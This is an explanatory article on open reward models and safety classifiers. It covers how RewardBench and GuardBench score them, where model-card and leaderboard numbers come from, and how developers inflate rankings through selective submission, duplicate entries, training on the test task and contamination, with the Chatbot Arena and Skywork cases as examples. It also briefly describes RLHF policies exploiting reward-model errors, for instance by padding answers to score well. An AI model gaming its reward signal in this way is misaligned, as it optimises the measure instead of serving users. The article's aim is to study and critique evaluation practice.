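# Leaderboards and model cards for open reward models and safety classifiers: what they reward, and what evidence a release should carry

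## What are open reward models and safety classifiers, and where do their published scores come from?

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which is meant to be higher for better answers. A safety classifier, also called a guard or guardrail model, takes a prompt, an answer or both and returns a label of harmful or safe. Both are usually language models adapted to a narrower job. Chatbot developers use reward models to train chatbots, and safety classifiers to screen what users type and what the chatbot writes back.

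Many developers give such models away. An open-weight release publishes the trained model for anyone to download and run, and an open-data release also publishes the training data. Most of these releases are on Hugging Face, a public site (a "hub") that hosts models, datasets and leaderboards, and they usually include test scores.

### Reward models

Training a reward model starts from comparisons. Human labellers, or a language model standing in for them, see one prompt with two answers and choose the better. The developer then takes a copy of a language model, replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and fits the result to the recorded choices, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe. The fit relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons.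 If answer A gets the score a and answer B the score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

If A scores 4.25 and B scores 1.60, then exp(4.25) is about 70.1, exp(1.60) is about 4.95, and the probability that a labeller prefers A is 70.1 / 75.05, or 93%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices probable. The penalty for each pair is log(1 + exp(rejected score − preferred score)). This is 0.07 if the labeller chose A and 2.72 if the labeller chose B.

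The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding ten to both leaves the result unchanged, so a score of 4.25 means little on its own, and scores from two different reward models are not on the same scale.

The two numbers in the example are close to real averages. *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, from Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, reports that a sound reward model gave average scores of about 4.25 to preferred answers and 1.60 to rejected ones across 985 pairs. The model still ordered only 76% of the pairs correctly, because the scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 3 in each group.

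Reward models have two main uses. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats over a large set of prompts. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting from the starting model, because without it, the policy can learn to produce strange text that happens to score well.

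The other use is best-of-N, in which the developer draws N answers to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward score, without training the language model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) did this with N = 16 in *RewardBench 2*. They drew sixteen answers to each prompt from one mid-sized language model, had each of 113 reward models pick a winner, and marked the winner as if it were the language model's only answer. Researchers call this a downstream test because it measures the system that uses the reward model, not the reward model alone.

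### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier can block a prompt before it reaches the chatbot or an answer before it reaches the user. The prompt and answer can have different labels. For example, a request for a bomb recipe is harmful, but a polite refusal is safe. A classifier of answers normally takes the prompt as input too, because an answer like "Yes, that would work" is harmless after a question about baking but perhaps not after one about explosives.

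Four figures describe how well such a classifier performs, and all come from one table of counts. The table below uses invented counts for a test on 1,000 prompts.

| | Flagged as harmful | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe prompts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

- Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of safe prompts that it flags: 45 / 900 = 5%.
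- Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful: 80 / 125 = 64%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71.

Precision and F1 depend on how common harmful prompts are in the test set. The same classifier, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, would flag 80 harmful prompts and 495 safe ones in a set of 10,000 prompts where only 100 are harmful. Its precision would fall to 14% and its F1 to 0.24.

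Most classifiers estimate the probability that a message is harmful and flag it if that probability reaches a chosen threshold. The threshold, or the mode in which a classifier runs if it offers several, is its operating point. In the invented test, a higher threshold might catch only 60 harmful prompts but raise only 9 false alarms. Recall would drop to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 1%, while F1 would stay at 0.71. A children's tutoring service might accept more false alarms to catch more harmful prompts, while a medical help line might prefer fewer false alarms, and neither could tell from F1 alone which it was getting. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* advises developers to state the threshold behind a published result or give results at several thresholds.

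### Why their errors spread

Mistakes by reward models and safety classifiers have wider effects than an ordinary chatbot's mistake in one conversation, because developers use the output of these models to train, filter or grade other models.

In RLHF, the policy adapts to whatever the reward model scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake. Length is a well-known example. Lambert and colleagues cite earlier work by Prasann Singhal and others that found a strong correlation between an answer's length and its reward. A policy trained on such a signal can learn to pad its answers. Best-of-N has a similar weakness on a smaller scale, since one bad answer that the reward model overrates can displace fifteen better ones.

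Filtering a dataset with a reward model passes that model's errors into the dataset. Skywork, an AI company that publishes open reward models, used this method for part of its training data. It trained a reward model on three other sources, used it to score every pair in a safety dataset called WildGuard, and kept only the pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher. The company observed better safety scores with little loss elsewhere. But the method also discards every pair that the first model got wrong, and a second model might have learned the most from those pairs.

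When a laboratory uses a classifier to measure how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, most of the measured rate can be false alarms. Suppose the classifier from the table has the same error rates on answers as on prompts. If 1% of the chatbot's answers are harmful, the classifier will correctly flag 0.8% of all answers and falsely flag almost 5%, for a measured rate of 5.75%. If 2% are harmful, the measured rate will rise only to 6.5%.

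### How RewardBench counts

In March 2024, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, launched RewardBench, now the best-known test of reward models. Each item consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately, and the item counts as a win if the preferred answer scores higher, however small the gap. Accuracy is the percentage of wins, and random guessing gives 50%.

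There are 2,985 items, which Ai2 filtered from an initial 5,123. They fall into 23 subsets and four sections.

| Section | Items | Typical preferred answer | Typical rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a stronger or better-rated chatbot | From a weaker or worse-rated one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Reads well but answers a slightly different request |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a dangerous request, or answers a harmless one that contains alarming words | Does the reverse |
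| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics | The same kind of work with an error |

A reward model that just favoured longer answers would do well on some items. In the easiest chat subset, the preferred answers average 2,283 characters and the rejected ones 646, by Ai2's count. The same model would do badly on refusals of dangerous requests, where the preferred answers average 597 characters and the rejected ones 1,828.

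The headline score is an average of section scores, not the share of all 2,985 items won. Items within a section normally have equal weight, but in Reasoning the 447 mathematics items together count as much as the 984 code items. A single Chat item therefore moves the headline score about five and a half times as much as a single code item. The original formula also included a fifth section, made of older public test sets, at half weight. Ai2 halved the weight partly because developers could train on the matching training sets and inflate the result. For ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the top open model in the 2024 paper, the five-part formula gives 89.0, while the four main sections alone average 90.8. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses the four-part average, so anyone comparing published RewardBench scores has to check that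 they follow the same formula.

Small gaps between scores are unreliable in any case. Interconnects reran the sound reward model mentioned above on the same 985 pairs, changing only how many pairs the computer processed at once, and accuracy rose from 76.4% to 77.6%. It estimates that most results of this kind have an unavoidable error of 1–3%.

Some models on the leaderboard were not trained as reward models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Ai2 scores an answer with a DPO model by measuring how much more likely the answer is under that model than under the model it was trained from. Ai2 also tests general chatbots by prompting them to choose between two answers. The successor benchmark, RewardBench 2, also has known correct answers, but most sections compare one correct answer with three wrong ones, which lowers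 the score for guessing to 25%.

### Where a published score comes from

A model card is the document that a developer publishes with a model, and on the Hugging Face Hub it is the first thing a visitor sees on the model's page. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, it should describe the model, its intended uses and limits, how the developer trained it and on which datasets, and its test results. A card can also include code. The one for a Skywork reward model has working code that loads the model and scores two answers to a school arithmetic problem. Cards are optional, and developers may leave sections out. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks many models by their score on one or more benchmarks. Cards and leaderboards usually differ in who supplies the scores. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub*, the scores on a card often come from the model's author.

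A self-reported score is one that the developer produced, and it can come from a standard public test. Ai2 publishes its test code, and its *RewardBench* software has an option that writes a result directly to the developer's model page. Skywork used the official script in September 2024 and reported that two of its models ranked first and third on the leaderboard. The developer still decides how to set up the run, how many versions to try, and whether to publish the result.

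A score can also come from the leaderboard's operator. To enter RewardBench, a developer posts a request on the project's GitHub page with the model's name, plus code if the model has an unusual design, and Ai2 runs the test with its common software. The leaderboard started with over 30 models and had more than 150 entries when Ahrabian and colleagues counted them. Running every model through the same code removes one source of unfairness, but outsiders could not reproduce the results for proprietary models, so Lambert and colleagues left those models out of their paper while keeping them on the leaderboard.

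The third source is outsiders, who neither built the model nor run the leaderboard. Academic groups have long published their own test results in papers. InfoQ (2026) reports that since February 2026 any user of the hub has also been able to propose a result for any model, which appears with a "community" label unless the model's developer hides it. Scores from leaderboard operators and outsiders are both third-party scores.

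Model cards and leaderboards can both publish scores that someone else produced. A model card can include a score from a leaderboard's operator, with a link to the source. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, the newer benchmark leaderboards on the hub collect scores from the models' own pages, so a score in a public ranking may be the developer's own claim.

An independent run cannot reveal contamination, which is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model can score well from memory, and it will get the same inflated score whether Ai2, a university or its developer runs the test. A reward model's score is inflated most if the training data contained the whole item, with both answers and the label that marks the preferred one, but copies of the prompts alone may also raise it. The code behind RewardBench's leaderboard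 includes a list of contaminated models. Detecting contamination requires either comparing the test items with the training data, which an open-weight release does not supply, or using a new test that the model cannot have seen.

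## Why do developers compete for leaderboard rank, and what does the competition reward?

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) is Skywork's first technical report on its reward models. Its abstract describes two models trained on about 80,000 preference pairs, the larger of them "currently holding the top position on the RewardBench leaderboard". The abstract gives no accuracy figure and mentions no chatbot trained with either model. According to the introduction, the series held first and seventh place in October 2024. The company had reported first and third only a month earlier, so a claim about rank can go out of date within weeks.

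Safety classifiers get similar publicity. GuardBench is a benchmark that researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre assembled from 40 datasets. When its leaderboard went live, IBM Research published *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, which reports that Granite Guardian, IBM's family of classifiers, took six of the top ten places. The four best Granite Guardian models scored 85% or 86%, and the four models from Nvidia and Meta scored between 76% and 82%.

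This is better evidence than IBM's own score would be, because outsiders built the test and publish the ranking. The count of six is less informative because it includes closely related models. Granite Guardian 3.0 8B and 3.1 8B are successive versions of one model, and IBM made the 5B model by removing redundant layers from an 8B one. A company that enters one model can hold at most one of the ten places, however good the model is.

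A rank also doesn't show how far a model is ahead of the next one. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026), a position paper on claims of record scores, cites a forecasting benchmark whose confidence intervals often don't separate the leading models.

### What a high place is worth

A high rank probably brings commercial chatbots customers and money. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that consumers, investors and technology companies treat voting leaderboards as a credible sign of quality. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) compares one such leaderboard with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different chatbots, and finds that models within 150 points of the leader handled 70% of the text. Better models would attract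 more users even without a published ranking, so this does not isolate the effect of rank.

Most open reward models are free, and their developers earn downloads, citations and a reputation for competence instead of money. IBM counted nearly 36,000 downloads for its top three classifiers. Liu and colleagues claimed influence over competitors, writing that their techniques and data had improved many of the top-ranked models on RewardBench. How much these benefits depend on leaderboard rank is unknown.

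Sociologists use the word *reactivity* when people change their behavior because someone is measuring them. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder developed the idea in a study of American law schools, which adjusted their admissions and spending to suit a magazine's ranking. In AI research, Orr and Kang compared benchmarking with sport in a 2024 paper. Raji and colleagues objected in 2021 to treating a few benchmarks as measures of general ability, because any test consists of particular tasks that somebody chose.

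According to the review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Koch and Peterson argue that competition over a single score has narrowed research by favouring methods that improve reliably with more data and computing power. Deep learning improves this way, while several older approaches, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded after about 2014. A researcher who needs a record score to publish is safest refining a proven method. The first Skywork report fits this pattern. It compared several training formulas, found that the standard Bradley–Terry one did best, and concentrated on selecting data. That may also have been the right engineering decision.

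### What shared tests do well

Without a common test, every developer would choose its own, and users could not compare the results. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) credits shared benchmarks with much of the progress in machine learning for this reason. Its main example is ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs that hastened the adoption of deep learning. Models that ranked high on ImageNet also tended to rank high on other image datasets. Anyone who picks a reward model from a leaderboard is similarly relying on its rank to hold on other data.

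ImageNet supplied training images as well as test images, so entrants competed mainly on method. Most language model benchmarks, including RewardBench, supply only the test and leave the training data to the developer. A developer can therefore collect training pairs that resemble the benchmark's items in subject, format and style without copying any of them. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from contamination and call it "training on the test task". It breaks no rule on most leaderboards and need not involve dishonesty. It is also hard to detect, because a search for copied items will find none.

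### Goodhart's law

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. His own version was that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) quotes it alongside the popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

A benchmark score is useful because it correlates with something the user wants. Suppose that reward models with high scores on RewardBench's Chat Hard section also judge unfamiliar answers well, perhaps because both depend on reading instructions carefully. A developer who then trains on thousands of pairs in the style of Chat Hard can raise the score without improving how the model reads instructions, which weakens the correlation. Goodhart's law doesn't specify how quickly this happens. It also covers two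 activities that call for different remedies: changing a model to suit the test, and selecting the most flattering result from unchanged models.

### Why the best of several attempts looks better than it is

Selection alone can inflate a score, even when a developer builds every model honestly and measures it correctly. Suppose a developer trains 27 versions of a reward model, all with a true accuracy of 90%. Their measured scores scatter around 90% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the developer publishes only the highest.

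If the scatter follows a normal curve, the chance that one version stays below a level z standard deviations above the mean is Φ(z), the area under the curve to the left of z. The chance that all 27 stay below it is Φ(z) multiplied by itself 27 times:

P(best of 27 is below z) = Φ(z)^27

This equals one half when Φ(z) = 0.5^(1/27) = 0.975, which gives z = 1.95. The best version therefore has an even chance of scoring more than 1.95 standard deviations above the mean, and on average it scores 2.00 standard deviations above. The developer publishes a score of about 92 for a model whose accuracy is 90.

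| Equally good versions tried | Average lead of the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The first few extra attempts bring most of the gain, and its size in points depends on how much scores vary between attempts. If a reward model wins 90% of the items in every section of RewardBench and its errors are independent, the section sizes imply a standard deviation of about 0.63 points in the headline score. The best of 27 attempts would then gain about 1.3 points. Versions of one model share many of their errors, so the real gain from this variation is likely to be smaller.

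Versions usually differ in quality as well, so picking the highest scorer also tends to pick a better version. Let τ be the standard deviation of true quality among the versions and σ that of the measurement noise. With 27 versions, the winner's measured lead over the average version averages 2.00 × √(τ² + σ²), and τ² / (τ² + σ²) of that lead is real. If τ and σ are both one point, the winner appears to lead by 2.8 points, of which 1.4 are quality and 1.4 are luck. A test on fresh items would preserve the lead due to quality and remove the lead due to luck.

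### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for chatbots. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. A model that leads another by 17 points beats it about 52% of the time.

Singh and colleagues examined about two million of these votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also sampled live comparisons from January to March 2025 to identify models that appeared under temporary names. Meta had 27 of these private variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories. Providers did not have to publish every variant's score, so they could test many and publish one.

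Private testing also gives providers data, because they see what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. They also trained models with a fixed budget, varying the share of examples that came from the site. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts in the style of the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little.

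They then tried selection themselves by entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena, the company that runs the site, disputed much of this. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. It had helped Cohere, where several of the study's authors work, test nine. From its own analysis, Arena estimated that testing 50 variants gave a benefit of about 11 points after 3,000 votes, which shrank towards zero as new votes arrived. It also objected that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the gain from training on the site's data might not appear on the site.

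The operator was right to question the largest number in the study. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing and gave two inconsistent figures, about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operator points out that the result depends entirely on how much variation the simulation assumes. It also says that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), an outside study, projects a gain of about 10 points from selection under human voting, at the number of votes a model typically has at launch. This is close to the operator's estimate.

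An 11-point advantage would still move a model up three or four places in a crowded table. Hays and colleagues report that in early 2026 the top model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. On the site's scale, that is a gap of about 56 points across 19 places, an average of about three points a place.

In the experiment with identical entries, the 95% intervals around the two scores were roughly 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10 or 11 points each. Two copies of one model would then differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. Arena was right to cite the overlapping intervals in defence of its measurements, but a provider that can discard the lower score still benefits from this ordinary noise.

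Arena and the study disagree over the data partly because they define open models differently. Arena put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused the study of reporting under 9%. The study's figure covers only models whose developers release everything, including training data. Adding its figure for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's count. As for whether the policy was public, Arena promised in the same reply to state explicitly that all providers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the earlier wording had not made this clear.

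Arena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. New votes remove the luck, as Hays and colleagues confirm, as long as Arena leaves the private votes out of the ranking. If it pools them, an 11-point advantage earned over 3,000 private votes will still be about 6.6 points when Arena removes the label.

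### Selection on a fixed test

RewardBench has no voters and its items are fixed, so a developer who enters the same reward model twice will get almost the same score both times. The experiment with identical entries would therefore show little there. But a fixed public test is easier to exploit in other ways. Ai2 publishes the items and the code, so a developer can privately score any number of versions, and no operator has a record of how many. Because the items never change, a version that wins by luck keeps its advantage for as long as the leaderboard exists.

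Tests that use a language model as judge can be even more vulnerable to selection. *Hidden Measurement Error* estimates that the gain from selection rises from 10 points to 41 if a single judge with a single prompt replaces the human voters. Adding votes averages out differences between people, but having the same judge mark more answers does not average out its peculiarities.

A fixed test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, a benchmark that reports many scores at once needs a number of test items that grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so a hundred times as many submissions would need ten times as many items. Deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks produced entries that ranked first on the test but not on held-out items. How often ordinary development produces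 such entries is unknown.

### Hidden training data and the market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a used-car market in which sellers know the quality of their cars and buyers do not. Suppose half the cars are worth $10,000 to a buyer and half, the "lemons", are worth $4,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay about $7,000. An owner who values a good car at $8,000 will not sell at that price, so only lemons remain on the market.

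Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, applies this argument to reward models, with the score in place of the car and recognition in place of the price. Wang was responding to Skywork-Reward-V2, which Skywork released in July 2025 with record scores but without its 40 million training pairs, and which showed signs of overfitting in a test Wang devised. Developers who publish their training data have little reason to train for the benchmark, because others can detect this in the data, while those who publish only the model face a much smaller risk. If readers give both the same credit for the same score, they favour whoever is more willing to tune for the test. Wang fears that careful open-data developers might then stop competing.

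The comparison with used cars fails in one important way: anyone can see whether a developer has published its training data, while a car buyer can't see which cars are lemons. Readers could discount scores that come without data, which would give developers with clean data a reason to publish it. Wang's outcome therefore depends on readers ignoring whether the data is published. A table sorted by score makes that easy to do, and one of Wang's remedies is for leaderboards to label every entry as open-source, open-weight or closed. Labeling only contaminated models could make matters worse, since a developer can avoid the label by hiding its data.

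Some evidence supports the assumption that publishing training data deters gaming. When Skywork published the data behind its first reward models, Nathan Lambert of RewardBench found that some of it overlapped with the benchmark, and the company released a filtered version. But developers also withhold data for business reasons, so withholding it is not itself a sign of gaming.

The prediction that honest developers will leave has less support. Wang offers it as a possibility and names nobody who has left. Besides recognition for a high score, developers can earn credit by publishing data that others build on, as happened with Skywork's first dataset. A developer who publishes only a model cannot earn that kind of credit.

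*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for gaming more broadly, in general language models, and found no clear sign of it. It compared benchmarks on which a leading laboratory had ever reported a score with those on which none had. If laboratories tuned their models for the benchmarks they report, the models should look more capable on those, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence about reward models, because other developers build them and test them on a handful of public benchmarks. The comparison also cannot detect tuning that raises scores equally on both groups.

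### Entering several copies

In 2026 several groups replaced such informal arguments with mathematical models. Hays and colleagues asked whether a developer gains by entering copies of the same model on a voting leaderboard. They made assumptions that favour the leaderboard, namely that voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts and that every entry is public. In their model, developers want first place on some list that matters to them, such as the list of open-weight models.

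Each copy of a model collects its own votes, so it has its own chance of a lucky score, which Hays and colleagues call the "lottery ticket" effect. Adding a copy also changes which opponents the other models face, but this matters little when each pair of models has enough votes. Hays and colleagues prove that with enough models and votes, a developer gains by adding a copy of any model that has a real but uncertain chance of winning. In the simplest case, ten developers each enter one equally good model, and each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead of one, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. In simulations based on Arena's published scores, adding one copy moved some models up seven or more places.

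Adding copies of other models can also change a model's rank. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) added ten copies of whichever model most helped a chosen target, which typically moved the target up one to seven places. One model rose from 19th to 4th. If votes were unlimited and fitted the formula perfectly, a new entrant would not change the order of the others, so these movements come from noise or from preferences that do not fit on a single scale.

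Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own entries in advance. The site would cap each entry's score at the lowest score among the entries its developer had ranked above it. Under this rule, if the developer of the two identical entries that scored 1,069 and 1,052 had ranked the lower-scoring one first, both would have received 1,052. The developer has to guess which copy will score higher by chance, so submitting a second copy gains nothing on average.

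Little of this applies to RewardBench, where a model's accuracy does not depend on which other models are in the table and an exact copy gets the same score as the original. But near-copies trained with different random starting points will make somewhat different errors, so the earlier calculation for the best of 27 applies to them.

### Training on part of the test

Developers can train on the items in a fixed benchmark, a vulnerability that a stream of new votes lacks. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) worked out how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place. They assume that training on a task raises the score on that task to 100% and changes nothing else. Real training on leaked items is less effective and can damage performance on other tasks, so cheating is harder than their figures suggest.

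What the competition rewards depends on how the leaderboard combines its tasks. With a plain average over m tasks, a model that trails the leader by d points needs m × d more points in total to catch up, and they are easiest to gain on the tasks where it has the most room to improve. For example, a hypothetical reward model that scores 96, 82, 90 and 92 on RewardBench's four sections averages 90. If the leader averages 94, the model needs 4 × 4 = 16 more points to catch up, and a perfect score on its weakest section would add 18. If that section is Chat Hard, training on 456 of the benchmark's 2,985 items is enough to take first place.

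Gordienko and colleagues compared four ways of combining tasks on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, two collections of tests for general language models. They report the share of tasks the median model would have to train on.

| How the leaderboard combines tasks | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 28% | 54% |
| Median score | 40% | 50% |
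| Majority of head-to-head comparisons | 51% | 50% |
| Average win rate against the other models | 78% | 92% |

They also prove that under the win-rate rule, finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This doesn't protect RewardBench's headline score, because the score has only four sections and a developer can check all 15 combinations by hand.

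The win rate is the hardest of the four to manipulate by training, but it depends on which other models are in the table, so adding or removing entries can change the order. A fixed benchmark that adopted it would share this weakness with voting arenas.

### An arms race with no resting point

Chen and colleagues study developers who train for the test without copying it. In their model, each developer's product has an underlying quality, and the developer can raise its score with extra training aimed at the benchmark. Rewards depend only on rank. Developers know the quality of one another's products, but the benchmark's designer sees only the scores. Chen and colleagues ask whether the contest has a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer can gain by changing only their own effort.

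It generally has none under current benchmark rules. A contest between two hypothetical developers shows why. Without special training, model A scores 80 and model B scores 79. First place adds 10 to a developer's payoff, and raising the score by a point subtracts 2.

1. B buys two points, reaches 81 and takes the lead at a cost of 4.
2. A buys two points and leads again with 82.
3. B raises its purchase to four points and reaches 83. The cost is 8, still less than the prize.
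4. A also goes up to four points and reaches 84.
5. B would now need six points, which cost 12. It gives up and buys none.
6. A no longer has a reason to pay, so it stops too, and B can start again.

The order on the leaderboard changes with the stage of the cycle. Chen and colleagues also prove that if such a contest settles, the final order follows true quality. However, the contest usually has no equilibrium.

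One proposed remedy is tune-before-test, in which the benchmark's operator trains every entry on the same small set of task-specific examples before testing it. Early training improves scores much more than later training, so once every entry has had the early gains, gaining another point takes so much training that a developer's best choice is not to try. Under certain conditions, the contest then provably has exactly one equilibrium, in which nobody trains for the benchmark and the ranking matches model quality. In a case study with models from the Qwen2.5 family, after 3,000 steps of shared training, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more to change the ranking. However, those models ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and rivals at the top of a leaderboard may be much closer together.

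This analysis fits fixed benchmarks well, including RewardBench. To adopt the remedy, Ai2 would need a separate set of training pairs for every section and enough computing power to train every entry. The score would also measure a tuned model, while users download the untuned one. On a voting site, developers can still compete to please voters, but random noise, which Chen and colleagues leave out of their model, also affects who wins.

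### Do competing models become alike?

Raman and colleagues analyse how developers might divide their spending among abilities such as coding and mathematics to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible. In their analysis, developers who find the same abilities cheap to improve tend to produce models with similar strengths, but those with different advantages can go on specialising even though they all compete on the same test.

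Raman and colleagues compared these predictions with Arena's records for 422 models between March 2024 and September 2026. The field became much more crowded. From July 2024, the leader's gap to the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and its gap to the fiftieth by 66%. Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. Yet some kept the same relative strengths and weaknesses throughout, and across all developers, these profiles were hardly more alike than random shuffling would produce. Raman and colleagues do not claim that the leaderboard caused any of this, since models and competition developed together.

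The theory assumes that developers maximise their win rate, as on a voting site, so it does not apply exactly to a test that ranks models by accuracy. Its main condition is still relevant to reward models, because many developers train on the same public preference data. Liu and colleagues report that several of the top entries on RewardBench used Skywork's data. Shared data makes the same improvements easy for everyone, which in the theory pushes developers towards similar strengths. It can also lead their models to make the same mistakes, which a ranking by accuracy does not reveal.

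## How far did contamination and overfitting distort the reward-model rankings?

Skywork's first preference dataset, which several of RewardBench's top entries used, contained prompts from RewardBench. Nathan Lambert, the benchmark's lead author, found them in the autumn of 2024. The dataset held 81,973 pairs from seven public sources, and 73% came from four sources made with a method called Magpie. In Magpie, a chatbot writes its own training prompts by filling in the blank template where a user's message normally appears.

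The overlap was probably an accident. Most of it was in Magpie Ultra, a set of 27,785 pairs with prompts written by Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Lambert suggests in a GitHub note, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, that Meta had trained Llama on some of RewardBench's prompts and that Llama then reproduced them. Meta could have done this without using the benchmark itself, because some of the benchmark's prompts came from popular training sets such as Alpaca.

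### What the search counted

Lambert's script compares each RewardBench prompt with the Skywork prompts and counts the sequences of 7 to 13 consecutive words that both contain. One shared sequence is enough for a match. An unbroken run of L shared words, if L is at least 13, contains 7L − 63 such sequences. The strongest match, a guessing game about the user's personality, had 2,128 shared sequences, which corresponds to a run of 313 words. The next two had 350 and 294, which correspond to runs of 59 and 51 words. These are clearly copies. Short matches can be coincidental, since two people could independently type "write a function that takes a list of integers", which the script counts as seven words because it ignores one-letter words.

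The script reported 673 matches.

| Section of RewardBench | Matches | Items | Largest possible share of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37 | 358 | 10% |
| Chat Hard | 41 | 456 | 9% |
| Safety | 65 | 740 | 9% |
| Reasoning | 530 | 1,431 | 37% |

Ai2 warned in its 2024 paper that some models might have trained on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench, two older chatbot tests it had reused. Those tests account for only 42 of the matches, compared with 233 for mathematics and 297 for code.

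The number of affected items may be well below 673. The script checks six of the dataset's sources separately and counts a test item once for each source in which it finds a match, so one item can count up to six times. Magpie Ultra alone matches 213 different items, so the true number is between 213 and 673. The code section also poses the same 164 problems in six programming languages. Each language has between 44 and 53 matches, so the 297 code matches may come from only about 50 problems.

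A match also does not show that a model was trained on RewardBench's answers, because the script compares only prompts. In the Magpie data, a Llama model wrote both answers to each prompt, and an older reward model, ArmoRM, chose between them. A model trained on such a pair was therefore trained on the same prompt with different answers, and possibly with a label that disagreed with RewardBench's.

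Lambert published the overlapping prompts and a copy of the dataset without the matching pairs, and added a warning flag to the leaderboard for models known to have trained on the original. Skywork released its own cleaned version, v0.2, but removed matching pairs only from Magpie Ultra. In Skywork's first report, Liu and colleagues (2024) show that this reduced the number of matching training prompts from 5,402 to 445, but the number of RewardBench items with a match only from 673 to 460. The cleaning therefore removed about 23 Magpie Ultra prompts for each RewardBench item that no longer had a match. Either Llama had repeatedly produced the same memorised prompts, or many of the matches were stock phrases.

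### Scores before and after cleaning

Skywork retrained both of its models on v0.2, which leaves out the shared prompts. If those prompts had inflated the original scores, the retrained models should have scored lower on RewardBench. The table combines Skywork's RewardBench results with scores on other tests from its second report, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average of seven benchmarks |
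|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original data | 92.5 | 73.1 | 71.8 | 62.0 | 70.1 |
| 8B, cleaned data | 93.1 | 71.8 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 69.1 |
| 27B, original data | 93.8 | 75.8 | 68.5 | 65.2 | 70.5 |
| 27B, cleaned data | 94.3 | 75.3 | 67.6 | 66.5 | 71.2 |

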